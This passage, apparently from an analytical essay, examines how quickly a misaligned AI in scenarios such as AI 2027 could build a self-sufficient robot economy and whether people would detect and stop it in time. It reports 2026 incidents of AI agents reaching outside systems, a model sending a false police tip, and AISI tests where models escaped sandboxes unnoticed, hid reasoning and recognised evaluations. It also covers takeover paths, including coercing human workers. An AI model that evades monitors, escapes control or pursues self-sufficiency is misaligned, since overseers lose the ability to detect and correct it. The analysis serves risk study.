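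Davidson and Hadshar don't expect raw materials to stop this growth, because people have always found substitutes or better mining methods. They worry more that some essential kind of equipment might not get cheaper with volume. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, one reader adds that a solar-powered factory can't double in less time than its panels take to generate the energy used to make them, which is about a year with present technology. Another replies that duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles within days, so the limit comes from current panels, not physics. Both may be right, and the limit from current panels would apply to the early doublings, which are the ones that matter in *AI 2027*.

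### Following the supply chains

In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He starts with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He then adds the equipment each industry needs, how fast it wears out, and the robots and computers that would replace the workers. He works industry by industry because dividing the value of all factories by the value of all their output would hide the parts of industry that grow slowly.

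With factories working their present hours, the growth rate is 0.56 a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by that rate gives a doubling time of about 15 months. If factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, the rate would be 0.79 and the doubling time between ten and eleven months. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes, the economy would double in just over two years at present hours. Construction delays and poorer ores slow growth somewhat. Oil is a more serious limit, because producing enough capital for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust it. Binder puts the doubling time of an economy that runs on solar and nuclear power closer to two years.

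These figures describe an economy that already consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy produces mostly consumer goods and services, and in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* Binder calculates how long the shift would take. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start small. Electricity would be slowest, taking about four years to double and another two to double again. In a simplified version of the model, putting 13% of output into autonomous factories doubles the economy in about five years, and putting in even 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

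Binder finds that converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses would save a few months at most, which seems to contradict the wartime comparison. Much of that capital is housing, which is no use as a factory, and most of the rest makes things people need. But he measures the saving in electricity, and he requires living standards to be maintained, which wartime governments did not. Robots are a small part of the economy and could grow much faster than the power supply at first. In his model, with factories running emergency hours, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation. In *AI 2027*, it would pass that number in early 2030, a little over two years after superintelligence arrives.

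Binder's build-up takes roughly twice as long. The difference might come from his conservative assumption that technology stands still, which would not hold with a superintelligence. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, he lets the economy redesign its plants and choose the cheapest production methods used since 1947, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Those shorter times apply only after the economy has shifted towards heavy industry.

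The agreement on about a year is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing factories' output with their capital, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with Forethought's treatment. All of them also assume that machines can already do every necessary job. An introduction to Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, complains that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they could be right.

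### What the doubling time means in robots

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Suppose factories reach that rate at the end of 2028, and their output then grows smoothly, doubling every T years, until Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. In those 18 months they would build 12 million × (T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(1.5/T) − 1) robots.

| Doubling time of output | Robots built in 18 months | Yearly output by mid-2030 |
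|---|---|---|
| Six months | 61 million | 96 million |
| One year | 32 million | 34 million |
| Two years | 24 million | 20 million |
| No growth | 18 million | 12 million |

If output grew half as fast, Consensus-1 would have only 25% fewer new robots. If production started at 100,000 a month instead of a million, it would have 90% fewer, or about 3 million even with a one-year doubling time. Over such a short period, the scenario depends far more on reaching a million a month than on how fast output grows afterwards.

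According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, a rate of about 50,000 a year. Reaching twelve million a year would require a 240-fold increase, or almost eight doublings.

Counts of humanoid robots vary a lot, partly because there is no agreed definition. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide totals of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese companies. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan,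 2026) quotes the head of another Chinese industry body as claiming more than 40,000, the highest of these figures. Even that pace, about 80,000 a year, is more than seven doublings short of a million a month. An American build-up would start further back, because China accounted for 77.9% of IDC's total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The rest of the world would need about ten doublings to reach a million a month by itself.

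If world output doubled every year, it would reach 12 million a year in 2034. It is now growing much faster. Counterpoint's first-half figure was almost four times the previous year's, and IDC's was more than five times. If output kept quadrupling every year, it would reach 12 million in 2030 without help from a superintelligence. But by the end of 2028 it would be only about 1.5 million a year, an eighth of the rate in the scenario.

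Fast growth from a small base often slows when suppliers can't keep up. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* identifies high-precision reducers, the compact gearboxes in a robot's joints, as the main shortage. It estimates that their supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year but expects that limit to rise. New factories also take time, and total production of all kinds of robots has doubled only about every three years. According to Binder, Epoch AI still considers 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand suddenly surges. In *AI 2027*, production reaches the upper part of that range at least a year earlier.

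Price is probably a smaller obstacle. Humanoids cost about $100,000 each when Todd wrote *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which assumes that each doubling of production would cut the cost by 20%, as it has for solar power. Ten doublings would then bring it down to about $11,000.

The missing doublings in *AI 2027* therefore have to come from factories that currently make something else. In the slowdown ending, converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, making a million a month would take all of America's car factories, or a similar number in other countries. Cars and humanoids use similar metal, motors, batteries and electronics, which makes conversion more plausible. But a car plant mostly assembles parts from other companies, and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the suppliers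 of many critical robot parts as still at an early stage. Those suppliers would have to multiply their output as fast as the car plants. Willow Run needed three years with nearly unlimited money, though superintelligent managers might be faster.

### Bodies, brains and repairs

The robots in this calculation also have to be good enough to replace people, and Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when that will happen. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and could come much sooner. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

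Lee's scepticism comes partly from years of reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship, a delivery company, was delivering lunch with small wheeled robots. The robots drove at four miles an hour and seemed to work very well, so he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still uncommon. He can't think of any hardware breakthrough they needed, and he suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had software ten years ago that handled 99% of situations, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

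These examples are good evidence that companies automating the economy for profit would not do it quickly. They are weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, where two governments in an arms race waive the usual rules and private investors put in trillions of dollars. Cotra also thinks that self-driving cars were delayed mainly by the need for better software, which an AI far more capable than today's could supply.

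She likewise thinks humanoid robots are of little use today, more because of their bad brains than their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors, moves very precisely and heals when cut. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose essay came up in the debate, argues that robots lack the sensors needed to produce suitable training data on touch. Engineers might get around this with other sensors, much as some driverless cars use radar and lasers to compensate for their cameras' weaknesses.

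Binder offers some support for Cotra. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remotely operated machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Intelligent control can evidently make up for many of a crude hand's limitations. But a person with a hook usually has another hand, and can spend a few extra minutes on a stiff bolt. A robot repairing chipmaking equipment might need much finer control. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, though perhaps only after machines were fitted with bigger knobs.

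His point about repairs is harder to answer. He describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. In the calculation above, factories build 32 million robots in 18 months. If each robot wore out after a year, about 24 million would still be working in mid-2030. If each lasted three months, fewer than 8 million would be, and nearly everything the factories made would go to replacing broken robots. Robots could repair one another, but that would take up their time and require a steady supply of motors and joints. A doubling time based on the cost of a robot is of little use unless we also know how long the robot lasts.

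Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers, and Chinese manufacturers have put humanoids on trial factory lines. But most of the recent growth in shipments comes from shops, theme parks and public places, according to DIGITIMES. A robot that greets visitors doesn't need strong hands or the ability to run all day, so the number of robots shipped is a fairly poor measure of how much human work they could take over. McKinsey says that to be commercially viable, humanoids still need large cost reductions, better dexterity, sustained uptime and safe operation without fences.

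Lee also estimates that getting from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take ten to twenty years. This is compatible with the one-year doubling time in *AI 2027*. If output starts at 50,000 a year and doubles annually, factories will have built 100 million robots after a little more than ten years and a billion after about fourteen. But Lee doesn't think that a suitable prototype exists yet, or that car factories can skip the early doublings.

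### The last 1% and how many people it takes

Lee expects most automation to leave some work for people. A robotic arm bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid robot and can do 90% of a job, as long as someone carries the parts to it. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of the work, pay people to do the rest, and expand their operations on that basis. They would then have little financial reason to replace the last worker.

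Binder replies that industry can grow rapidly before every task is automated. If people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. By then the machine economy will probably have found a way to automate the rest. By the same reasoning, if people do 1% of the work, output can grow a hundredfold. This is a good reply to the objection that the last 1% prevents rapid growth, but the AI still depends on people until that work is automated.

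Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed that the number was of that order. If it were 50 million, automating 99% of their work would reduce it to 500,000, provided industry stayed the same size. If industry also grew a hundredfold, it would need 50 million people again. AI comes to depend on fewer people only if automation reduces the labor needed per unit of output faster than output grows, so a fast-growing robot economy could still halt if its human workers quit.

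The number of human workers an AI needs determines which kinds of takeover are possible. An AI that needs tens of millions has to keep a society going, by controlling governments as Agent-5 does or by making whole populations dependent on it as Sable does. Those workers could also bring it down by refusing to cooperate. An AI that needs 5,000 could pay them well, threaten them or find people who already want it to win, and it could house them in the fortified headquarters Karnofsky describes. Cotra says that once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important to takeover scenarios.

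She finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people handling what was left. Lee doesn't, because the work is spread across so many places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and deal with a breakdown at a particular mine in Chile. Even if each place needed only one person for an hour a week, that person would have to be nearby. He isn't sure whether the total number of people needed is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. An AI could fly specialists around or let distant mines close, but it would have to accept delays and a smaller range of materials.

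If robots could do all of this, the race ending of *AI 2027* would have roughly enough of them. The 32 million robots built by mid-2030 are comparable to Cotra's guess for the human workforce, and each could work three shifts. But by then the scenario's AI population is much larger than today's, and many of the robots are building new factories.

### Chip plants and mines

Machines already do most of the handling in modern chip plants, where vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between processes. Lee expects the routine tasks there to be automated by now, leaving people to fix machines when something goes wrong, including at night. These repairs draw on the unwritten knowledge of Taiwan's engineers.

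Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that running these plants without people would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't convinced, since removing the workers would save their salaries but might not make the machines run any faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and new plants in America are short of trained staff. Lee agreed that more plants would be valuable but thought the shortage might be of expertise rather than physical labour. If he is right, the first useful automation would be an AI that learned what the experts know and guided ordinary workers through an earpiece. That would make chip production much easier to expand, while people would still do the physical work and control production.

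One reader of Binder's series thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to an industrial explosion, because the chip industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for slow deliveries. He conceded that his tables might be hiding the problem inside a broader category. Another reader suggested using older kinds of chips, which are much easier to produce in quantity than those that need the most advanced lithography. If chip production did lag behind, the world would be full of robots, but the AIs running them would still rely on a few human-run plants for chips.

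Mining is more automated in some respects. Several large open-pit mines in Australia use driverless trucks to haul ore, though people still maintain the trucks and deal with unexpected problems. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's accounts, so even a large increase in its costs would hardly slow growth. But it matters more for self-sufficiency than its share of output suggests, because mines are scattered across the world and each has its own equipment and geology. Collier raised a similar worry about thousands of minor components, which nobody may have much incentive to automate one at a time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at about the same time, just as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions together.

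### Measurements that would change their minds

Cotra and Lee named many of the same things to watch. Lee wants to know how many humanoids companies make, and their abilities, cost and ease of repair. He treats humanoids as an early warning because a robot that can stand in for a person anywhere could eventually take over the last 1%. A rapid rise in their numbers, even if the robots weren't amazing, would be a sign that he was wrong, while impressive progress in robotics with very few humanoids would suggest that people will remain essential.

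By that test, the growth in 2026 is some evidence against his view. It would be stronger evidence if the buyers were factories and mines that ordered again after a year of heavy use. Shipment totals don't include the figures that would be most informative, which are the average time between breakdowns and the number of human technicians per hundred robots.

Cotra would like to see graphs of progress in robotic hands and of humanoid robot production. If hands are still bad, she wants to know whether engineers could build a great one for $100 million but have no commercial reason to, or whether nobody knows how. She would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robot control stopped improving over the next couple of years, or if machines of any kind failed to take over more of the chip and power supply chains. She also leaves open the possibility that superintelligent AIs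 will bypass robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines, and progress in robotics is weak evidence about whether they will.

She also wants someone to map the whole system that keeps AI running, plant by plant, recording what people do and what machines do. The map would show how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Repeating the count every year would show whether the AIs needed fewer people or whether a larger industry was hiring them for different jobs.

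## Whether outsiders would notice and act in time

Slow progress on factories gives people more time to stop an AI, but that helps only if they use it. An AI that needs human-run power stations until 2039 could still become self-sufficient if nobody realised what it was doing, or if people did realise but left the power on.

Let S be the time from the day an AI starts working against the people who run it until it is self-sufficient, and D the time from that same day until someone who could stop it gets a serious warning. Let R be the time from that warning until they have stopped it. The AI becomes self-sufficient first if S is less than D + R, or if the response fails.

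To stop the AI, someone with authority has to want to act, and everyone who could block the action has to go along with it, whether they are ten committee members or fifty governments. They also need a method that still works and whose consequences they can accept. Each of these takes time, and if any one is missing, the AI keeps running, however early the warning came.

### *AI 2027* in months

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 begins working against OpenBrain in September 2027. The *New York Times* reports on the safety team's memo in October, so outsiders find out after about one month (D). The robot economy can probably run without people by around October 2029, about 25 months after Agent-4 begins (S). That leaves outsiders two years to respond.

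In *AI 2027*, people have the means to respond that October, because Agent-4 hasn't left the company's data centres and the government agreed on an emergency shutdown system in August. Two members of the Oversight Committee could reverse its 6–4 decision by changing their votes. The order of events therefore depends mainly on people choosing not to respond. Concealment matters more afterwards, when Agent-5 makes sure that the committee never gets a second warning as good as the first.

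Suppose instead that the two members change their votes, and it takes three months to work out a plan, bring in the other companies and shut everything down. People then finish in January 2028, with 21 months to spare. From that baseline, we can vary one period at a time until the AI finishes first.

| | If the committee votes to stop | The AI comes first if this changes to |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | October 2027 | Later than July 2029 |
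| Response | Three months | More than two years |
| Self-sufficiency | October 2029 | Earlier than January 2028 |

Outsiders would have a wide margin for acting in time. They would be too late only if Agent-4 stayed above suspicion for 22 months instead of one, or if their response took eight times as long. None of the estimates for robot factories puts self-sufficiency before January 2028. Yudkowsky's scenario does, because it takes only a week in the laboratory. At that speed the AI would have to keep its secret for only a few days, and even a unanimous committee would act three weeks too late.

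In *AI 2027*, however, outsiders may have to act before the AI becomes self-sufficient, because the point of no return probably comes in December 2027. A three-month response that starts in October would be a month too late.

This may be too strict, because some parts of a response are more urgent than others. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain begins by cutting off Agent-4's shared memory. It can do this immediately and at little expense, and can reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong. This step keeps Agent-4 from building Agent-5 and gives the company months to find out what Agent-4 has been doing. A government that could agree quickly on a small first step would need much less foresight than one that had to decide on a permanent shutdown in eight weeks.

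Slower industrial growth gives officials more opportunities to change their minds, though it doesn't help if they keep refusing to act. If a new leak or accident had a 10% chance each year of making the government act, the chance would be 19% over two years and 72% over twelve. Agent-5 would spend those years trying to lower the yearly chance, so 72% is probably too high.

### How long detection takes at present

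Several AI models got onto real computer systems or websites in 2026 without their developers intending it, so there is now some evidence about whether people would notice and act in time. In the quickest case, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to this case as an example of how much easier it is to notice misbehaviour when an AI leaves plenty of evidence.

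Outsiders can go months without learning what an AI system has done. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October, which is 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called a delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

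One incident went unnoticed for even longer, until Anthropic searched past transcripts. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff checked those in August and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and nothing else as serious turned up.

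In all four incidents, somebody had set up the test wrongly and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so these weren't escapes by a scheming AI. They are still useful evidence about detection, because a complete record of the January incident had existed for seven months and nobody had read it.

Delays of minutes, 81 days and seven months are all short compared with the two years available in *AI 2027*. But they probably understate how long detection takes, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. The models involved also weren't very good at hiding. Rein says recent incidents left much evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. He warns that such records are useful only if the AI can't tamper with them, and wants developers to protect the systems that store and display them as carefully as any other critical security equipment.

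### Models that are harder to watch

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts to set out how people might lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected in May.

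One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can read it. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them show any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

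In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, scored 32%.

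How worrying this is depends on how many times an AI would have to get past the monitor. An AI with a 45% chance each time would succeed five times in a row about 2% of the time, if the attempts were independent. The monitor also caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions. A long conspiracy like Sable's would give a monitor many chances to catch it, but an AI that needs to do only one simple thing unobserved already has fairly good odds. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

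Good behaviour during a test is also becoming weaker evidence. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents write down much less of their reasoning once they learn that a monitor is watching. Agent-5 passes every inspection partly because it knows what the inspectors want to see. A current model that correctly guesses it is being tested has an early form of the same advantage.

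### What outside reviewers can tell

Governments mostly depend on the companies for this kind of information. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from Anthropic's own models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

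If the risk is low only because the models' abilities are limited, that reassurance will stop holding as the models improve. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't ask for any redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions, but in a crisis a government couldn't rely on an outside check that a company can block.

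A later review, based on much more data, covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. In *AI 2027*, less time than that passes between the leaked memo and superintelligence.

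So well-informed people can see a warning and still be unsure whether it is one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. In practice D lasts until the evidence persuades somebody with authority, and the leaked memo didn't persuade OpenBrain's committee.

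Factories are easier to observe than an AI's reasoning, so outsiders could notice a million robots a month leaving an economic zone without monitoring the AI itself. By then, however, the robots would look like a success. An inspector would have to establish whose instructions they will follow in two years, which a satellite photograph can't show.

### The will to act

The incidents of 2026 also tested, at least on a small scale, whether people were willing to respond. In an article for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, who are not neutral observers, write that agents first broke loose inside OpenAI in May. OpenAI disclosed some of this at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it had been considerably worse than first announced.

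On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI". METR published his evidence as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and Cotra describes some researchers and industry leaders who thought the danger was urgent enough to justify slowing AI development as a whole.

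That is a more cautious reaction than the one in *AI 2027*, where an even more alarming memo doesn't slow OpenBrain at all. Nobody in the Sable story suspects an AI, whereas in 2026 two companies, several evaluators and the Senate all blamed one within months. But slowing some training is much easier than shutting down the most valuable product in the world while a rival is two months behind. The companies chose how much to slow down and could reverse it. The evidence suggests that people will react to an AI's misbehaviour when they have to give up fairly little to do so, but it is a poor guide to what they would do if they had to give up a lot.

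### Sabotage instead of agreement

The more people who have to agree, the less likely they all will. If stopping an AI required ten governments to cooperate and each was 90% likely to do so, the chance that all ten would is about 35%. In Steven's story with three competing companies, more than a dozen countries refuse inspections that might have found hidden copies of Agent-4.

A country willing to attack doesn't have to wait for agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers can already stop each other. If one state seemed close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, covertly at first and then, if necessary, by bombing the data centres. Since every state knows this, none should dare to try. The paper calls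 this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction. *AI 2040* adapts it to enforce a treaty, but here it is meant to work without one. The paper recommends that governments make the threats explicit, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

Critics doubt that a rival government would know when to strike. AI improves gradually, and a model on the verge of superintelligence looks much like any other model to outsiders. A government might wait too long for certainty, or act on a suspicion and start a war over an ordinary training run. Critics also doubt that the damage from a strike would last, because the target would still have its engineers and algorithms and would probably build its next data centre underground.

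Supporters reply that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger to deter. A government with $50 billion of hardware in one desert has reason to be careful even if it doesn't know exactly what would provoke an attack. Projects of that size are hard to conceal, and spies can find out a good deal about the rest. This argument is reasonable while the most dangerous AIs need enormous sites, but it wouldn't be if somebody found a way to run one on a few thousand chips.

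In *AI 2027*, a Chinese attack on OpenBrain's data centres in October 2027 would have made the committee's vote irrelevant, and R would have been a matter of days. But China's leading model also turns out to be misaligned, so America would have had to attack DeepCent at about the same time. By 2028 both governments are taking military advice from the AIs they would need to attack. Sabotage doesn't require countries to agree, but each government still needs a warning it believes and the will to act on it. Deterrence is meant to restrain ambitious governments, whereas an AI that expected to lose its data centre would have a reason to copy itself somewhere else first.

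### Whether the means would work

Once an AI has spread, stopping it is much harder than cutting the power to one company. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three drastic options. Governments could shut down much of the internet, or set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics over a large area. They could also release other software, possibly including AI, to hunt the rogue system or take over the computers it needs. None is dependable. The first two would do enormous harm to people and might miss some copies, and the last could leave the world with two uncontrolled AIs.

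These are options for a late stage. In October 2027, Agent-4 runs in data centres that OpenBrain owns, where someone could stop it by cutting the power. In Steven's story, it has copies in several countries a month later. The means of stopping it become less effective while people are still deciding, and shutting down an economy that has come to rely on AI also becomes more disruptive. If the response is delayed by a year, a job that would have taken three months can take years or become impossible.

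RAND's other study of 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is somewhat more encouraging. It examines three ways an AI might try to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American that to succeed, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and be able to survive without them. All three methods would be extremely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, but RAND's researchers couldn't rule any of them out.

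A slow, difficult project gives people time to notice it and fight back. Existential Risk Observatory objects that this argument assumes people would still be able to do so. An AI that already governed a population could order one part of it to kill another, or have a small group make weapons on some pretext. Historical genocides show that those in power can carry out mass killing even with primitive technology.

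The two positions are compatible if they concern different periods. The difficulty of killing everybody protects people while they still control armies and power stations, but that protection largely disappears once they lose control. By 2030 in *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 meets all of Vermeer's four requirements except the aim of causing extinction. RAND's work is therefore a good argument that an AI would struggle to kill everyone early on, but a much weaker argument that it would struggle if it waited.

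### Buterin's defenders

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains almost magical abilities within a few years while everyone else defends themselves roughly as they would have in the early 2020s. He argues that a world able to build a robot economy by 2029 could also defend itself better against disease, with cleaner indoor air, tests that detect a new infection within hours, and much faster vaccines. He makes similar arguments about computer security, where AI can help defenders find and repair flaws, and about persuasion, where people could have AI assistants that warn them about manipulation. He still thinks slower AI progress would be safer.

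If he is right, the open break becomes riskier for the AI, and it would have to wait longer before acting. People would get more warnings and be better equipped to respond. Sable's plague, for example, depends on nobody knowing for a month that anything serious is spreading.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay to add comments. The plot of *AI 2027* contains an answer to Buterin. By 2030 people do have advanced technology, but Consensus-1 designed it, runs the factories that make it and would operate most of the defences. Even a superb disease-detection network would not help if Consensus-1 both released the disease and reported the results.

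So the disagreement is about who controls the defensive technology. Buterin's assistants and sensors help if many independent groups own them and they run on several unrelated AIs, at least one of which isn't secretly misaligned. Elara-3 is such an AI in Steven's story, and Agent-4 gives up its plans for conquest largely because of Elara-3. *AI 2027* has no AI that could do this, because the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and all the others are too far behind.

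Whether others would be that far behind depends on how AI progresses, which Buterin discussed with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth itself speeds up, a small lead widens. If a sudden discovery lets the leader jump ahead, it may be able to find all the other improvements before anyone else. For example, a company with a constant two-month lead is about 26% better than its rival if abilities double every six months, but four times better if they double every month. Most of *AI 2027* takes place under the faster kind of growth, which is why its defenders never catch up.

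A government that uses last year's AI to inspect this year's also falls further behind as AI progress speeds up, even if it acts without delay. Buterin's argument is strongest in the slower scenarios, where there are years to install air filters, and barely applies to Yudkowsky's scenario.

### Can anyone test these stories?

In the Mechanize essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a more general complaint. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of AI motives makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about earlier systems, so nothing that happens before the catastrophe could count against it. Even if an AI seems friendly, it may be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with a plot, they say, but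 the suspicion is silly without specific evidence.

Defenders of the theory reply that a prediction that is hard to check may still be true, so people should be less confident in it rather than assume the opposite. They add that someone who expects the same superintelligent AI but a happy ending can't test that ending in advance any better. One reader of Mechanize's essay objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count, arguing that theoretical arguments can be good or bad too and that people have to decide what to do before the results are in.

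These replies defend making such a forecast but add no support for it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are also correct that a theory that fits every possible observation isn't supported by the ones that occurred. Karnofsky's AI that does nothing except behave well is the clearest example of this problem, because for years it would look exactly like an AI that really was well-behaved.

The charge is aimed at the book and fits *AI 2027* less well. That scenario gives dates and quantities, and its authors have publicly graded the early ones. People can also measure parts of the timing condition by tracking how long incidents take to come to light, how many robots there are, and what companies give up after a warning. Only the last part of the plot, in which a trusted AI turns on people, can't be tested, because nobody would be left to record the result.

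Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a prediction that is easier to check. Like the semi-outsider reviewer of the book, they expect a period in which AIs are neither powerless nor unstoppable. They compare AIs in that period to Microsoft today, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't conquer the world. They expect people to notice and correct problems during this period, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In the timing condition, they expect S to be long and D + R to be short and getting shorter.

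An AI that can break into another company's systems but can't stop anyone from shutting it down has presumably entered that middle period. People noticed the incidents of 2026, and the developers changed their training afterwards, much as Mechanize would expect. But Mechanize's prediction also depends on detection keeping up with the models, and AISI's results suggest that it isn't. If a model gets past the monitor three times as often, people have fewer problems to learn from, even if they respond well to every one they find.
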